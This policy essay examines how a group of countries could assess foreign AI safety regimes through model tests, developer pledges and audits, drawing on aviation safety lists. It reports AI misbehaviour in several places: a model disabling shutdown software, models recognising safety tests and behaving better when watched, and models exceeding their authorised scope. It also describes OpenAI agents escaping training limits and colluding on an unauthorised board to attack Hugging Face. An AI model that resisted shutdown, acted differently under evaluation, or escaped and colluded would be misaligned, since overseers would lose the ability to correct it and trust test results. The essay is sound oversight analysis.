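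The software that runs a model during a test, called a harness, can matter as much as the scoring. It gives the model its tasks, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with a standard harness, which kept only the notes Astra selected to carry forward. It scored 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

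Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that its own coverage made this mistake. OpenAI had already shown in July how much similar harness changes affected Sol's score, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). These puzzles don't test safety, but tests of hacking ability also need a harness.

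To compare two developers fairly, the club should use the same harness for both. To find out how much damage a model could do, it should use whichever harness works best for that model, since a determined attacker would. The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, an article on the Korean news site OhmyNews, compares two models on a very hard general exam. Without tools such as web search, Claude Opus 5 beats DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 56.3 to 36.8. With tools, if the figures are right, DeepSeek wins by 63.9 to 63.6.

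Small choices about how to run a test also affect the results. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Language matters too, at least for censorship. CAISI found in 2025 that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A club would need to settle all these choices before testing, because otherwise a government that disliked a result could point to a reasonable method that gave a better one.

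### Models that recognise tests

Some models can tell when they are being tested and may then behave differently. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them at nearly the American rate. The finding comes from Neo Research, and *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models. Because American models also recognise tests, a club would have to worry about its own members' results too.

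Beijing-based Fangcun AI ran 34 tests on a DeepSeek model in October 2026, a rare public assessment of a Chinese model's safety by a Chinese group. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model did better than earlier versions on several tests. When warned that a shutdown was coming, the model disabled the shutdown software 39 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

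Safety tests can rank models in the wrong order if some models recognise the tests and behave better in them. Suppose model A recognises 80 per cent of tests. It breaks its operator's rules in 1 per cent of the tests it recognises, and in 10 per cent of both real situations and the tests it doesn't recognise. Testers would see it break the rules 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 per cent of the time. Model B never recognises a test and breaks the rules 5 per cent of the time everywhere. Model A would look safer, although it breaks the rules twice as often in real use.

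A model can also behave differently for reasons unrelated to testing. According to Just Security, the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on subjects politically sensitive in China. A standard coding test would miss this. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns of properties in Chinese models that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". That is a fair reason to test more widely, but if a club used it to discount every good result, Chinese developers would have no way to pass.

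### Developer, country or law

Even a perfect test of a model would not test its country's rules, because models developed under the same rules can get different results. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested. Models from a single developer can also differ. OpenAI tested whether its models exceed their authorised scope when a task is hard or impossible. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The two models came out within months of each other, and no change in American law explains the difference.

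American law is also a poor explanation for why American models refused more biology questions than Chinese models, because the United States has no federal frontier safety statute. California's SB 53, fear of lawsuits, demanding customers or the convictions of company staff may all have contributed. A club that treated these refusals as proof of a good regime would be rewarding the United States for choices that a few companies made and could reverse next year.

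Capability scores have still other causes. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* links the lag in Chinese models to tighter American controls on chips and to developers' efforts to prevent distillation. A White House official has accused Moonshot of distilling an American model to build Kimi K3. If these accounts are right, Kimi K3's hacking score partly reflects American technology and export policy.

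In a country with only one frontier developer, nobody can separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the company. Cross-border sales make it even harder to attribute test results to one country's rules. The weights of GLM-5.2, for example, are the same file in Beijing, Paris and Sacramento. If a European rule led an American company to improve a model it sells everywhere, tests in every country would show the improvement, and an assessor who grouped models by the developer's nationality would credit the United States.

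Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that his company's tests had not identified problems specific to DeepSeek, and that he wanted to highlight some problems that large models share. He added that outsiders can examine open-weight models more easily than closed ones. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so testers may find more faults in those models for that reason alone.

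To isolate a regime's effect, researchers would need to run the same test on models from before and after a new rule, both for developers the rule covers and for developers it doesn't. If harmful answers fell by 12 points in the first group and 5 in the second, the rule might account for the 7-point difference. But safety laws usually cover every company that serves a market, so the second group would consist of companies that stay out of that market, and these may differ in other ways. Both groups would also be very small. With three developers in each, there are only 20 ways to divide the six, so even if every covered developer improved more than every uncovered one, the result would have a 1 in 20 chance of arising by luck.

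China's standard for generative AI, which took effect in November 2025, allows a better test because it covers political content in detail but doesn't name biological weapons. Researchers could download Chinese open-weight models from before and after that date and ask them about both subjects. Suppose refusals rose from 60 to 85 per cent on political questions and from 50 to 55 per cent on biological weapons. Because the same companies made the models, a general increase in caution would explain only about 5 points of the rise in political refusals, and the standard would be a likely cause of most of the rest. Just Security reports that CAISI has found models agreeing more with Communist Party positions with each new release, which fits this pattern but doesn't establish it.

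CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 compare models from two countries, but they were not designed to separate the effect of the law from other differences. Another study may have done so, though the newer laws have had little time to produce any effect. Developers' published results would not help much for China. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 releases by nine Chinese companies. The article gave no comparable figure for American companies.

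### A minimum for a named model

Test results can support a decision that a named model met a minimum standard on a certain date, but not a grade for the model's country. A grade for China based on the simulated network attack would have changed between GLM-5.2 in June and Kimi K3 in July, even though the law didn't change.

The decision would have to specify the exact version of the model, the harness, the number of attempts and whether the filters were on. It should lapse when the developer changes the model or its safeguards. Everyone would face the same questions, as in the common stress tests that supervisors run on banks. For an online service, the club could set a limit on dangerous capability and admit a model above that limit only if its safeguards held. For an open-weight model, the limit would have to be firm, and the test would have to take place before the weights are released.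 This was possible with Kimi K3, but there was little time. Moonshot opened the model to users on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th, and the two institutes released their first results on the 23rd.

The club could not use such a minimum to judge the models that a developer keeps for internal use, how well the developer guards its weights, or whether it reports accidents. To judge these, the club would have to rely on the foreign regulator or an audit of the developer.

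Governments that restrict foreign software have tended to use a simpler test. When the United States banned Kaspersky's antivirus products in 2024, it based the decision on the company's exposure to Russian law, regardless of how well the software performed. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that the United States restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement in October 2026. A company restricted by name has no score to aim for. A club that wants developers to respond to its tests has to be willing to admit a rival's model that passes.

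## Voluntary commitments by developers

The leading American developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. No federal statute requires this, but they have promised it in their own policies and in joint pledges with governments. A club judging the United States, or any other country that relies on such promises, would have to decide whether they can substitute for a law. The EU's carbon charge gives credit only for binding schemes. An AI club might also give credit for promises, because it cares about what developers do and promises can change that.

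### Joint pledges since 2023

In 2023, companies began making eight commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and guarding their weights. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish by February 2025 a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risk below those thresholds.

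Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, made a separate pledge through a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about how they manage risk. The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds, but the Chinese pledge included no such promise.

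Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text of a newer pledge, which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. They also agree to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate" and in line with existing practices, so a company that now allows little outside testing could probably comply without allowing more. The governments include Britain, France, Japan and Canada, but not the United States or China. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta or xAI.

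### Government access before release

In the United States, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Under the order's terms, nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence. The order adds to older agreements under which, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains, CAISI tests major developers' models before release for risks including biosecurity and cyberattack.

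Companies accepted the framework at a White House meeting in August, but the administration does not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes some of its contents, citing people familiar with it. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, though a source said officials had not clearly defined either phrase. Open-weight models appear to fall outside it. During the review, the developer would hold the model in a secure environment and limit its own employees' access. If that is accurate, the framework covers internal use, which China's filing procedure does not.

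Some lawyers and policy analysts doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. Mondaq suggests that it may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, calls it a "de facto licensing regime". A club might welcome such a regime, but it couldn't count it as comparable if it isn't allowed to see the threshold and tests. Semafor pointed out before the meeting that companies the White House had not briefed might have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms.

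### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its main provisions, which commit each company to four layers of control:

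- "robust internal controls" that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors

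The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The text says it may make sense over time to turn these steps into law, but for now they have no legal force of their own. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes the Accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method.

The outside auditor checks only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could get a clean report, as it could from an Illinois audit. The Accord commits companies to fix problems, but its published provisions don't require them to hold back a model until they have done so.

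CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed on some deadlines. On 3 December they undertook to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by that January date. The deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has kept its commitments, such as hiring an auditor, but not whether the minimum standards are demanding.

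### How well companies have kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of follow-through. It turned the eight White House commitments of 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies got zero, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent.

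As in some governance indices, a zero may mean only that the company published nothing, and withholding security details is partly sensible. The study is therefore better evidence of how little outsiders can confirm than of how often companies break their commitments. Both are almost equally problematic for a club, because it can't give credit for security measures that nobody outside the company has seen.

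The Seoul commitments are easier to check, since companies promised to publish a safety framework by a deadline. By METR's count for 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one. Publication doesn't show that a framework is good, however. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the results ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent.

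One of the most common gaps was the lack of a capability threshold for pausing development. This matters more than the low totals, because the central promise in Seoul was to stop if risks became intolerable. If a company's framework doesn't specify when risks become intolerable, the company can keep the promise whatever it does.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies' overall conduct rather than their compliance with a particular pledge. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts reviewed eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five (xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud) got a D or D−. No company got above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling much more capable systems.

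These grades predate the events of 2026, so a club shouldn't treat them as current. They still suggest that voluntary commitments work unevenly within one country. xAI and Meta had signed the same Seoul commitments as Anthropic and OpenAI and were subject to the same federal law, but their grades were closer to those of the Chinese companies.

### A dropped pledge and several pauses

Anthropic made one of the industry's most specific promises in earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It committed to pause training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

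The company's reason was that a pause by one developer might make the world less safe. If the careful companies stop while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This is a serious argument. It rests on the same collective problem that Nordhaus described for climate policy, and it applies to nearly every burdensome promise that a company makes alone.

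Critics replied that the pledge was valuable because it would bind Anthropic when stopping became expensive. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told *Time* magazine that he understood the change but worried that moving away from fixed thresholds could let danger grow gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm. For a club, the way the pledge was changed is at least as worrying as the content of the change, because Anthropic could replace its central safety promise by publishing a new version, without any regulator's agreement.

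Later that year, several companies did make real sacrifices to slow down. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. The company's post *Path to Astra* says it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, another agent got round the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic said in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

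No statute required these steps, and they are probably the best evidence that developers can show restraint even in a country without a frontier safety law. Delaying a model costs money and lets rivals catch up, so a company that only wanted good publicity could have chosen a less expensive step.

On the other hand, the pauses came after models had escaped, when investigators in Washington and Brussels were already asking questions. The companies may have feared lawsuits or new legislation as much as the models. The pauses still have some value, since a country where developers fear lawsuits and legislation has some of the protection that a law would provide. But the companies chose what to stop and for how long. OpenAI, for example, said it would resume once it was confident of its extra safeguards.

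The written pledge was also a poor guide to what a company would do. An assessor who had read only the policies would not have predicted that in February Anthropic would give up its general promise to pause, or that it would still pause part of its training that summer.

### Should a club give credit?

A club seeking comparable protection has a reason to count companies' promises, because a promise that a company keeps can protect people more than an unenforced law. South Korea has a statute on frontier models but isn't yet imposing fines. A developer that voluntarily stops a risky training run has done more for safety than one that ignores such a statute. Companies can also act faster than legislatures, within days rather than years.

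The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* adds that the government may be able to enforce public promises. If a company falsely announces that it has strong controls, the FTC could treat the announcement as deception. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) also mentions private lawsuits, and action by the Securities and Exchange Commission if a listed company's broken promise materially misled investors. The law firm expects such standards to spread into contracts and insurance, and courts might use them to decide what counts as reasonable care.

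Enforcement through deception cases works best on precise promises. A lawyer could show that a company had hired no auditor, but would struggle to show that its controls were not "robust", a word that Cato notes nobody has defined. The threat of a deception case gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises, and it doesn't apply to a company that never promised anything.

That last problem is the most serious for judging countries. Cato asks what would happen if a new frontier developer declined to follow the Accord, and finds no clear answer. The developer most likely to move to a country without a statute is one that doesn't want to make promises, and the pledges there would bind only the companies that signed them, whereas a statute would apply to the new developer from the first day.

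Credit for pledges could also weaken the incentive to legislate, because a government that gained access to the club's markets through its companies' pledges would have less reason to pass a law that those companies might oppose. But if the club gave no credit, developers in countries without a law would gain nothing from making better promises.

### Conditions for a promise to count

The failures so far suggest that a promise should be specific enough for an outsider to recognise a breach, which rules out thresholds that a company never states. It should also be public, unlike the American access framework. Someone the developer doesn't control should check whether the developer keeps it and report the result. The World Internet Conference similarly wants coordinated verification, so that others can check, compare and track safety commitments over time.

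Leaving should also be costly, or the promise will last only as long as it is convenient. Suppose a developer has promised to delay a model that fails its safety tests, and releasing it on time would be worth $400 million. If outsiders have a 25 per cent chance of discovering the breach, being caught would have to cost the developer more than $1.6 billion for it to keep the promise for purely financial reasons. A fine as small as California's would barely affect that calculation, but losing access to the club's market might.

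A company can avoid even that loss by changing the promise before breaking it. A notice period would help. If a developer had to announce any weakening a year ahead and follow the old version until then, it couldn't escape a commitment as soon as it became burdensome.

Finally, a regulator or court should be able to enforce the promise. SB 53 makes large developers' published frameworks enforceable but lets the developers revise them, so the notice period is still needed.

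| Condition | Seoul commitments (2024) | White House Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Partly: a deadline and a duty to stop, but companies set their own thresholds | Partly: dates for the first steps, but "robust" is undefined |
| Public | Yes, though some signatories published no framework | The text is public, but the four layers don't include publishing audits |
| Externally checked | No: companies only had to explain how outsiders were involved, if at all | Yes in principle, by an auditor that the company chooses |
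| Costly to leave | Only through lost reputation | Only through lost reputation and the government's displeasure |
| Enforceable | Not by themselves, though laws such as SB 53 now cover the frameworks of some signatories | Perhaps, through the FTC or securities law |

Neither the Accord nor the Seoul commitments pass. The Accord is stronger on outside checks and the Seoul commitments are stronger on when to stop, so a pledge combining the two would be better than either. The government's displeasure could be a heavy penalty. Cato cites export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as an example of a de facto market ban. But it also objects that the Accord sets no limits on what officials may do, and a club can't rely on a penalty that officials might impose for other reasons or not at all.

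For now, a club could reasonably use these promises as evidence about the companies that made them, and ask each company for its auditor's report, but it should not call the United States comparable because of them. Congress could change that without writing a detailed safety code. It could require every frontier developer in the country, including new ones, to adopt such commitments, publish the audits and give notice before weakening any commitment. The Accord's signatories have said that a law along those lines may make sense.

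## Certifying individual developers or whole countries

A club could certify individual developers. If Anthropic submitted a favorable auditor's report, for example, the club could admit it without deciding whether the United States as a whole had a comparable safety regime. Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries instead. Aviation regulators have long used both approaches.

### What each approach gets right

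Certifying developers is practical because there are few of them. The club's inspectors could visit each one and check which tests it ran before its last release and who can copy the weights. Someone judging a country has to infer these things from statutes and fines.

Certifying individual developers is also fairer to careful companies. The EU bans every airline certified in Tanzania because it considers the country's oversight inadequate. Eze (2026), in *European Union Maintains Aviation Safety Restrictions on 12 African Countries*, points out that such a ban doesn't necessarily mean every airline has failed an inspection. Certifying whole countries would likewise exclude a careful AI developer because its country has no safety law, which the developer has no power to pass.

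The main argument for certifying countries is that governments have more power over developers than the club does. A developer lets the club's inspectors in to gain access to the club's market, and it can send them away once that access is no longer worth the trouble. A government can demand documents, question staff and punish violations even if the company exports nothing. Its law also covers companies that never applied for a certificate. The EU's airline ban covers Liberia and Sierra Leone without naming any airline from either, so an airline founded in Liberia tomorrow couldn't fly to Europe.

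Like credit for pledges, certificates for developers can weaken a government's reason to legislate. Suppose three developers in a country with no safety law sell $10 billion, $6 billion and $1 billion a year to the club's members. If the club excludes the whole country, $17 billion of sales depends on passing a law, and all three companies have a reason to lobby for one. If the two largest can get in by paying $50 million each for an audit, only $1 billion still depends on the law. The companies with the most political influence may then be happy without one. But they might still lobby for a law, since a company that has already paid for good safeguards could want its rivals to have to pay too.

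### Two ways to restrict foreign airlines

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates countries, not individual airlines, against the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, inspectors look at eight elements of oversight, including legislation, staff training, licensing and surveillance. They put a country in Category 1 if it meets the standards and Category 2 if it doesn't. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a single deficiency, such as a shortage of trained staff, is enough for Category 2, so the programme works much like setting a minimum for every oversight duty.

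The EU can ban one airline or all the airlines of a country. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2019) lists the grounds: verified evidence of serious safety deficiencies at an airline, an airline that can't or won't correct them, and an authority that can't or won't do so. It also explains that the EU took over these decisions from its member states because an airline banned by some of them would land at the nearest airports in countries that still allowed it, and passengers would finish the journey by bus. A club whose members made separate decisions would have the same problem with AI services, and users could get around a ban without travelling.

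| | US programme | EU Air Safety List |
|---|---|---|
| Who is judged | A country's aviation authority | One airline, or all airlines certified in a country |
| Effect on airlines already flying there | Existing flights continue under closer surveillance, with no expansion | A ban, or a restriction to certain aircraft |
| Effect on airlines not yet flying there | They can't start | The same ban, which also warns travellers elsewhere |
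| Latest numbers | 4 of 84 entries in Category 2 | 154 airlines banned |

The American figures come from the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), a list dated 18 April 2025. The FAA had not replaced it by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FAA’s Latest Published Results List Places India in Category 1* (2026). One of the four entries is a joint authority for six Caribbean states.

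As of the June 2026 update, the EU bans 126 airlines because of poor oversight in 16 countries, another 22 because Russia certified them, and six for their own deficiencies, according to The Brussels Times. Two more may fly only certain types of aircraft.

The EU also makes exceptions to its country-wide bans. KT Press' *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026) reports that Angola's aviation authority fails the test, yet two Angolan airlines, TAAG and Heli Malongo, may fly to Europe. In Algeria, the EU banned one airline rather than the whole country. It banned Air Express Algeria after the EU's aviation safety agency refused the airline an individual authorisation, but the national carrier, Air Algérie, is unaffected.

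Both systems rely on ICAO standards but can reach different results. Suriname was in Category 1 on the American list two months before the EU banned all Surinamese airlines. Venezuela is in Category 2, but the EU bans only one Venezuelan airline, Avior.

Both systems let a restricted airline hire aircraft and crew from an approved airline, under certain conditions. An AI club could similarly let an approved company host an open-weight model from an unrecognised country behind the company's own filters. That would reduce misuse by the host's customers, but it wouldn't change how the developer trained the model or guarded its internal systems.

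### Whether the ratings improve safety

Mexico is a good example of a country responding to a rating. The FAA downgraded it in May 2021, and Mexican airlines couldn't add routes to the United States until September 2023, when Mexico regained Category 1. The downgrade also hurt American airlines, which couldn't sell seats on flights that Mexican partners operated, according to Crónica's *México, bajo la lupa de EU con nueva evaluación de seguridad aérea* (2026). *FAA-Herabstufung*, a report on the German site airliners.de, says that Mexico gave its aviation authority more money and 100 new staff to avert a downgrade. La Razón's *Auditoría de FAA arroja 21 observaciones de seguridad* (2026) reports that a new American audit of 339 items produced 21 findings. Inspectors planned a follow-up visit in December, and the result is due in February 2027.

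India lost its Category 1 aviation safety rating from the US in January 2014 and recovered it in 2015. Kyrgyzstan's airlines spent 20 years on the EU's list of banned airlines, until June 2026. The threat of exclusion probably works faster when access is worth more to the excluded country and its government can afford better inspectors.

Centre for Aviation counted 16 of 88 countries in Category 2 in January 2014, but the category had four entries in 2025. Part of this drop reflects which countries the FAA still rates, since Ghana and Nicaragua, both in Category 2 in 2014, no longer appear on the list at all.

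Research supports the idea that national oversight matters. *International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) found a relationship between countries' compliance with ICAO standards and fatality rates. An earlier thesis with the same title (Spence, 2013) found that fatality rates fell as compliance rose, regardless of a country's wealth or the size of its commercial aviation. Neither study tested whether a downgrade or ban caused fatality rates to fall.

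The European Commission concluded in *Evaluations show EU aviation safety legislation on the right track* (2019) that its list of banned airlines gives other countries a strong incentive to improve. But the Commission was evaluating its own programme, and some of its evidence is thin. It inferred a deterrent effect partly from having investigated many cases and banned few airlines, which could also mean that most of the airlines it investigated were already safe enough.

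### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor needs access to an AI developer's models, records and staff to verify how the developer works. The models include versions that only employees use and versions without safeguards. The records include test logs, security alerts and the minutes of meetings where managers approved a release. The auditor should interview staff without their managers present, because a log may not show that someone raised a concern and lost the argument.

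Illinois will legally require part of this from 2028 through annual audits. Wilson Sonsini says the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published material. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden says it covers the developer's obligations under the Act and its internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on safety frameworks, and Wilson Sonsini reads it the same way. On that narrower reading, an auditor might not have to check whether the developer had reported its accidents. A club that wanted to rely on Illinois audits would first have to settle which reading is correct.

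### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on the developer for income has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditing firm's only clients are three frontier developers, each paying $20 million a year. A harsh report could cost the firm a third of its revenue, and few other developers could replace the lost client. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) devotes an appendix to the risks of "auditee pays" arrangements and alternatives to them. A club could collect fees from developers and assign the auditors itself.

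Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois requires conflict-of-interest screening and the publication of audit reports. A California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by those on it. Such a register would help a club find out who is auditing and whether anyone has complained about them, but enrolling doesn't prove that an auditor is competent.

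Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* proposes giving private bodies a much larger role. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them, and developers would buy regulation from one of these regulators. Competition could produce better methods than a ministry would. It could also attract developers to the most lenient regulator, so the arrangement works only if governments are willing to withdraw licences. A club could license the private regulators itself, but it would then need most of the expertise it wanted them to supply.

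Airlines already have a private certificate that governments use. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), a trade body, runs a safety audit with 916 standards, and 449 airlines were on its registry in May 2026. The FAA uses the audit when it approves foreign airlines for codeshares, and the EU's safety agency uses it when authorising foreign operators. IATA (2026) reports that registered airlines had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. Safer airlines are probably more likely to sign up and pass, so the difference can't all be due to the audit.

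AI has no comparable profession yet. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that CCIA, a technology industry association, raised this objection to the Illinois bill. The industry has an interest in avoiding audits, but the objection is reasonable. A club would need people who understand both auditing and frontier models, and most people who understand frontier models well work for the companies that would be audited.

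### How sure, and for how long

Auditors can't read every record, so a certificate should state how much confidence it offers. Suppose 5 per cent of a developer's safety test records are incomplete. An auditor who checks 20 records at random has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one incomplete record. Checking 60 raises that to about 95 per cent. These percentages don't hold if the developer hides the worst records before the auditor draws the sample. To detect that, the auditor needs direct access to the developer's systems.

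*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels, which a club could use to require more assurance where an error would do more harm. The club might accept a sample of documents from a developer whose models are well behind the frontier, but require direct access and continuous monitoring for one whose models can carry out serious cyberattacks.

A certificate also goes out of date. If a developer releases a new model every two months, an annual audit leaves several models unexamined. The club could require a new check every year and after any major release, serious incident or change to the safety framework. IATA's experience suggests that these checks needn't cover everything. In 2025, its audits that focused on each airline's main risks covered fewer standards than its conventional audits but found twice as many failures on average.

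Embedded evaluators could cover the time between audits. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. Someone with an employee's access can notice that staff have stopped following a procedure, or that an internal model has become much more capable. But an evaluator who shares an office with the developers for a year may come to adopt their views. Before relying on embedded evaluators, a club should find out who pays them, whether they can report a problem without the company's permission, and whether the company can remove them.

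### The EU's route for individual developers

The EU already lets a developer prove that its own approach is good enough. If the developer of a model with systemic risk doesn't follow the Code of Practice or an official European standard, the AI Act requires it to show the European Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that the developer compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warns that companies outside the Code may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

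Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, so it had to show compliance by other means. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to do the same for transparency and copyright. The Commission doesn't appear to have published a decision on whether either company's measures are adequate, so other developers can't learn from these cases what it would accept.

This is a useful precedent for a club, except that Meta has a legal duty. It can choose how to comply, but the Commission can fine it for failing to. A developer from a country with no safety law would have no such duty at home, so the club would have to create one by contract.

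### Clean exports and risky models at home

A certificate can also lead to resource shuffling, which in the carbon market means exporting the cleanest steel and changing nothing else. Suppose a developer has two models. The first reliably refuses dangerous requests, passes the club's tests and serves customers in the club. The second is better at designing viruses and has no filters, and the developer sells it at home and uses it for research. The club's certificate for the first model is accurate, but a virus designed with the second could still spread to the club's members, and so could the second model if a thief copied its weights.

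The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which began in one of OpenAI's security tests, showed that a model can do harm before anyone exports it. METR reported in August, after investigating, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

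A certificate for OpenAI's public products would have missed all of this, because the failures were in how OpenAI isolated its test and monitored its agents, and no customer was involved. An audit of the whole company could have examined both, and an embedded evaluator might have noticed the message board. *Frontier AI Auditing* favours auditing whole organisations over auditing only individual systems. Even then, an auditor might have checked the written isolation procedure without trying to break out of the test environment.

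The certificate should cover every model that the company trains or runs, including models in testing. It should also cover the whole corporate group. Otherwise a parent company could put its exports into a well-run subsidiary and keep the riskier work elsewhere.

Even this does not prevent shuffling between companies. If a country's two careful developers sell to the club while its three careless ones serve the home market, every certificate could be accurate and the careless developers would carry on as before. Only a decision about the whole country would put pressure on them.

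### A country decision with exceptions

The club could combine the two approaches by borrowing from the EU's aviation list. It would judge the country first, and that decision would normally apply to all the country's developers. It could then admit individual developers from a country it had rejected, or exclude individual developers from a country it had approved.

| | Developer meets the club's standard | Developer has serious, verified failings |
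|---|---|---|
| Recognised country | Normal access | Suspended until it corrects them |
| Unrecognised country | Limited access for a fixed period | No access |

In a recognised country, the club would rely on the local regulator and wouldn't audit every developer. It would step in only when it had good evidence against a particular developer, as the EU did with Air Express Algeria. In an unrecognised country, the burden of proof would be on the developer, which would pay for an organisation-wide audit and accept unannounced inspections. Because the club couldn't fine the developer under local law, it would also require a deposit that it could keep if the developer broke the agreement.

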